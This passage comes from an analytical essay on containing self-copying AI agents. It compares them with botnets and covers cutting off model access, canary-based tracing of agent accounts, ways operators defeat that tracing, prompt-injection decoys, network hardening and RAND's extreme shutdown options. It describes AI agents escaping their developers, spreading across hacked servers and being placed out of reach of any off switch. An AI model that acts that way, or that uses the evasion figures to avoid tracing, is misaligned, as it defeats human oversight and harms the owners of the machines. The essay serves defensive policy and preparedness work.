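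If an agent downloads public weights from Hugging Face, as some of Palisade's did, the site's download records could help defenders, but they would have to find a few suspicious downloads among a great many ordinary ones.

### Interruptibility

Conficker kept running after defenders cut it off from its writers, but the hosted agent stops when the company cuts it off from its model, because the harness can't choose its next step alone. The files stay on the hacked machines and the stolen passwords are still compromised, but nothing there acts on them any more. The company can cut off every copy at once without touching anyone else's computer.

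Cutting off access to a model can affect more users than intended. In a June 2026 case described in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and the last users regained it almost three weeks after the order.

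Closing one account is much more precise, but the operator can open another. If the agent uses an open-weight model, several companies may offer that model as a service, and defenders would need all of them to refuse service. Conficker's version C posed a similar problem, since one uncooperative registry out of about 110 could have undone the work of the rest. Defenders are in a better position with a closed model because its maker controls it.

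When an AI agent runs on rented processors, the cloud provider can shut down the machine, which stops that copy of the agent rather than only cutting off its communications. Some hosting firms are known for ignoring complaints, so in some places this requires the police. Payment firms can also help, as banks did against spammers, because freezing an agent's account would stop it from renting more machines.

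Only removal works against the self-contained agent on hacked servers. Owners would have to clean their machines one at a time, as they did with Conficker, and close the security hole that let the agent in, or another copy could infect them again.

Owners of machines taken over by an AI agent would probably clean them up faster than the owners of Conficker machines did, because the intruder's model ties up an expensive processor that could be earning money. Companies that own such machines also usually employ people to look after them, whereas nobody looks after most of the routers that carry Mozi. This advantage would disappear if capable models came to run on ordinary home computers, and cleanup might then take as long as it did for Conficker.

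Perez argues that control over AI agents is split among many parties, so stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. He had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded cases of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he kept, about 80 percent had no stop. Where a stop had been possible for an agent, the missing element was mostly the technical means, not the legal authority. The database covers everything from deepfakes to robots, so its figures are weak evidence about agents that copy themselves, but the finding on agents fits the self-contained case well.

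### Steerability

Police could control Emotet's bots because the malware accepted commands from a server that the police had taken over. The hosted agent's harness similarly runs whatever commands the model company sends back, so in principle the company could send one that deletes the harness or reports which machines the agent controls.

No AI company is publicly known to have answered an agent's request with a delete command, but companies already handle some requests differently. Perez describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Sending a delete command goes further because it would alter files on a stranger's computer, and the company would have neither a warrant, as the FBI had for Emotet, nor the owner's consent. If the aim is only to stop the agent, not replying is simpler.

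The self-contained agent has no server for defenders to capture. It doesn't need Conficker's signature check either, because it receives no updates. But it does read text, including web pages, files and error messages. Such text sometimes redirects agents from their task, which security researchers call prompt injection. Defenders could leave instructions on decoy machines telling an agent to stop.

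An instruction from defenders might work on some copies of an agent. But a model can respond differently to the same text, and developers are training models to ignore instructions from strangers, so defenders couldn't rely on this method as police relied on Emotet's update channel.

Copies that cooperate might be easier to mislead. The copies in the Toronto experiment shared passwords and reserved targets, so a defender who controls one infected machine might be able to feed false entries to the others, as outsiders once did to the Storm botnet. Nobody has reported trying this with agents.

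If self-contained copies have no channel back to the criminal who launched them, nobody can steer them, including the criminal. An operator who wants to keep giving orders has to set up a place where the copies check for them, and defenders know how to attack such places.

### Attributability: tracing an agent to an account

Every request from the hosted agent is charged to an account. Chocron and colleagues propose a way for someone who encounters an agent to find that account. An authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal (a "canary") in something the agent will read, then asks model companies to search their logs for it.

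Suppose an agent is harassing a shop's customer-support desk. Police have the shop reply with a message containing the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19, and they record when it was sent. They give the code and a narrow time window to each participating model company, which searches the requests it received in that window. If the code appears in a request, the company can identify the session and the account. It can warn the account holder, suspend the account, or give the police the details through the proper legal process. The police don't see anyone else's sessions.

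An agent that doesn't answer messages is harder to reach, because the police have to guess where it will go next, leave signals there, and set an alarm that records when the agent reads one. If they guess wrong, they find nothing.

In the tests without filtering, exact codes worked every time. But speech-recognition software can mishear a code, and an agent that summarises a long conversation may leave it out. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals made of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood, the topic or the layout of a web page. The authority secretly picks five features from a longer list and works them into the content. The company runs a classifier over every session in the window and reports those that show enough of the five.

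| What the agent was doing | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Solving hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The error rates in the last column look small but would produce many false matches. If a company has 100,000 conversations under way in the window, a 1.5 percent error rate matches about 1,500 wrong conversations along with the right one. With nine features and a threshold of six, the error rate drops to 0.2 percent, which still gives about 200 wrong matches, and the method then finds only 79 percent of marked conversations. Repeating the test on the same agent would narrow the list if a session that matched wrongly once was no more likely than others to do so again. Chocron and colleagues rightly present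 the output as a list of candidates for people to review.

They also tested operators who try to defeat the tracing. Automatically rewording everything the agent read lowered the share of conversations that could be traced to 83.1 percent and barely affected web pages. An operator who knew the whole list of possible features could lower that share to 19.2 percent, though web pages stayed at 93.9 percent. In separate runs, this kind of interference also cut the share of hacking exercises the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent.

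These results come from laboratory tests. A language model wrote the conversations, and the hacking exercises were fifteen custom-made puzzles. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marked ones easier to recognise.

The simplest version could be useful soonest, and it doesn't always need planning. A model company can search for any long string that appeared in the agent's input and nowhere else in that time window. Hugging Face's servers presumably held file names that no one else had, and the agents read many files there. If there had been an agreed channel, Hugging Face could have sent a few of those names, with times, to the large model companies on the first day. But as Chocron and colleagues point out, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask for help.

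Identifying the account may not identify the person running the agent, because the account holder may have given a false name or the agent may be using an access key stolen from a legitimate customer. Police would then need payment records, as the National Crime Agency did with Emotet.

The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines or on stolen ones, since no company has the logs. Chocron and colleagues think this gap is smaller than it seems, because even serious attackers use hosted models. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to get into several Mexican government bodies. These cases are good evidence about today's attackers but weaker evidence about self-copying agents, because anyone who wants copies to last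 has a strong reason to avoid a company that can switch them off. The Toronto group picked an open-weight model for its worm partly for this reason.

To find out who was behind a self-contained agent, investigators would have to use the methods they used on Conficker. The weights wouldn't identify anyone, because everyone who downloaded the model has the same file. The prompt, the harness and the addresses behind the earliest attacks might help, but the search could take years.

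If an agent escaped from its developer, there might be no criminal to find, only a company that hadn't noticed the escape. *Infinite Potential* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were behind it. Correctly attributing the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state could start a conflict, a risk far greater than any involved in naming Conficker's writers.

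### Whether ordinary defences are enough

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped most of WannaCry's spread by registering a domain name, doubts that AI has changed much. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he argues that worms have spread faster than people can react for decades. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow by comparison, attacks that use them are still very rare, and criminals can usually buy a service for whatever they want to automate.

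He proposes making networks hard to move around in before anyone breaks in. Windows can keep password data where an intruder can't read it, and give each computer its own administrator password. Firewall rules can stop office computers from connecting to each other when they have no need to. When an alarm has few innocent explanations, the system should disconnect the computer without waiting for an analyst.

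Palisade's tone is the opposite, though its conclusion is not quite. It warns that there is "no single off switch" for a growing population of agents that nobody owns or can easily shut down.

Hutchins and Palisade can both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Hutchins is advising an organisation that wants to protect its own network, while Palisade is asking what happens to everyone. Owners who installed Microsoft's fix were safe from Conficker's best-known attack, but millions didn't install it, and the worm ran for years. Hutchins himself complains that many companies neglect the basics and react too slowly to alarms, so even if good defences exist, as he argues, most machines may not have them.

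Palisade's and Hutchins's figures on speed are compatible, though the two seem to disagree. Palisade worries that an agent makes a copy in 30 to 60 minutes, faster than people can respond. Hutchins cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first hacked machine to another or to gain higher privileges. These figures measure different things, but the agents were hardly faster than ordinary criminals. A company that needs days to react is too slow to stop either.

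People disagree about how good AI attackers are. Hutchins's main evidence is a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. He estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people.

The same test gives some reason for caution, because the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and its results were still improving at the largest budget the institute tried. The break-in at Hugging Face, two months before Hutchins wrote, is stronger evidence against him, because the agents got into real systems with professional security staff. But Hugging Face noticed the intruders and stopped them, which supports Hutchins's other point, that an intruder inside a network has to do things defenders can detect.

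OpenAI could also switch those agents off, because it ran the models. Hutchins's advice would probably have worked very well against the open-weight agents in Palisade's and Toronto's experiments, which got into machines through simple planted flaws.

METR and Palisade also disagree with Hutchins about what is likely. He judges by what criminals do now, and neither Palisade nor the Toronto group found self-copying agents in the wild. Palisade judges by the trend, which rose steeply for Claude models within a year. The most useful missing fact is the number of servers that are reachable from the internet, have a suitable processor and contain a flaw that an open-weight agent can exploit. Palisade suspects that the number is small, but nobody has published a measurement.

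Even if nobody owns the copies, every machine they run on has an owner who can turn it off, so "no off switch" is also slightly too strong. For hacked servers, the difficulty is finding these owners and getting them to act, which also slowed the cleanup of Conficker.

### Extreme measures

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer assumes the AI can keep running without people to maintain its machines, which is far beyond anything in the experiments, and finds none of the three measures considered reliable.

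Outsiders could try to shut down AI agents by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulses would also wreck power grids that people need, and other nuclear states might mistake the launches for an attack.

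Shutting down the internet would be somewhat less drastic. The easiest target is the domain name system, which relies on 13 root servers. Twelve organisations run them, nine based in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day. But software can connect by numerical address without a lookup, as Conficker did when it attacked other computers. Vermeer also considers two other methods. The largest network companies could withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but this would need the cooperation of many firms outside the United States. Cables and exchange points could be physically disconnected, but there are too many to disable completely.

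Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet. Blocking Conficker's domain names also left existing copies running, but it did the public almost no harm. Shutting down the internet would cause massive economic harm, and the self-contained agent would lose little except the chance to reach new machines.

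Vermeer thinks the third measure, special-purpose AI tools, is relatively more likely to work, though it remains speculative. Some of these tools would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while others would find and delete its copies. Both kinds would have to break into other people's machines on a vast scale, and a tool strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control. The closest botnet precedent is the update that shut down most of Mozi, and whoever sent it had a valid signature.

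Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they don't reach the whole world. Against the agents that exist now, local measures look more useful than any of the three global ones, because these agents can run their models only on fairly expensive processors, which can be turned off without a nuclear weapon.

### What to arrange beforehand

Conficker's defenders spent more than two months of the outbreak finding out who could block domain names and persuading them to do it. Vermeer concludes that planning with partners before a crisis would make possible local and national responses that a government can't improvise alone.

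The simplest preparation is an up-to-date contact list, which ICANN lacked when it approached the registries. A list for AI agents would cover model companies, firms that offer open-weight models as a service, cloud providers, large network operators and payment firms. It should name someone at each who can act at night, and someone should call these contacts periodically. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* begins the harder task of identifying, for a selection of risks, who could act and where nobody can.

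These people also need authority to act. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume. American law has no AI-specific power to halt a system that is already running, and the order to Anthropic in June relied on export controls. Perez proposes requiring each party that can halt an agent to keep that ability, and giving the government emergency power over underlying infrastructure such as cloud services. Some of Conficker's registries refused to block a name without a court order, so a rule naming the judge and the deadline would have helped a lot.

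Any such power needs limits, because defenders make mistakes. Some analysts believed that China had taken over Conficker domain names without checking who owned them. A cloud provider that shut down the wrong customer's servers could do much worse harm. Perez thinks the law should weigh the risk of stopping too much as well as the risk of stopping too little.

Someone must also decide when an incident is serious enough for an emergency response. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI system should trigger one. They recommend shared criteria, fixed steps for raising the alarm, and regular exercises. Meanwhile, two AI companies have loosened their policies on self-copying. Palisade reports that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from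 the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

The tracing method would also need an advance agreement on whose requests model companies accept, how long they keep logs and how many false matches they can tolerate before suspending anyone. The companies could rehearse a trace with a harmless agent run by a volunteer, which would also test the method on real traffic. A company that first hears of such a request during an attack will ask its lawyers, and the agent may no longer be traceable by the time they answer.

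A neutral party should hold the data about infected machines from the start. The Conficker group found one only after several companies had begun collecting their own data. For AI agents, the sensitive data would include captured prompts and stolen passwords as well as addresses.

Conficker's defenders were mostly volunteers with other jobs. A response to AI agents should have paid staff, a multi-year budget, and enough people to handle a second outbreak during the first.

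For the self-contained agent, the most valuable preparation may be a register of large groups of suitable processors and who runs them. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, mainly to improve awareness and information sharing. Such a register would also show defenders where copies could be running and whom to contact. It is the nearest equivalent to Conficker's list of domain names, although it would always have gaps, whereas defenders could compute Conficker's list exactly. The register would become useless if the models shrank enough to run on anyone's desktop computer.
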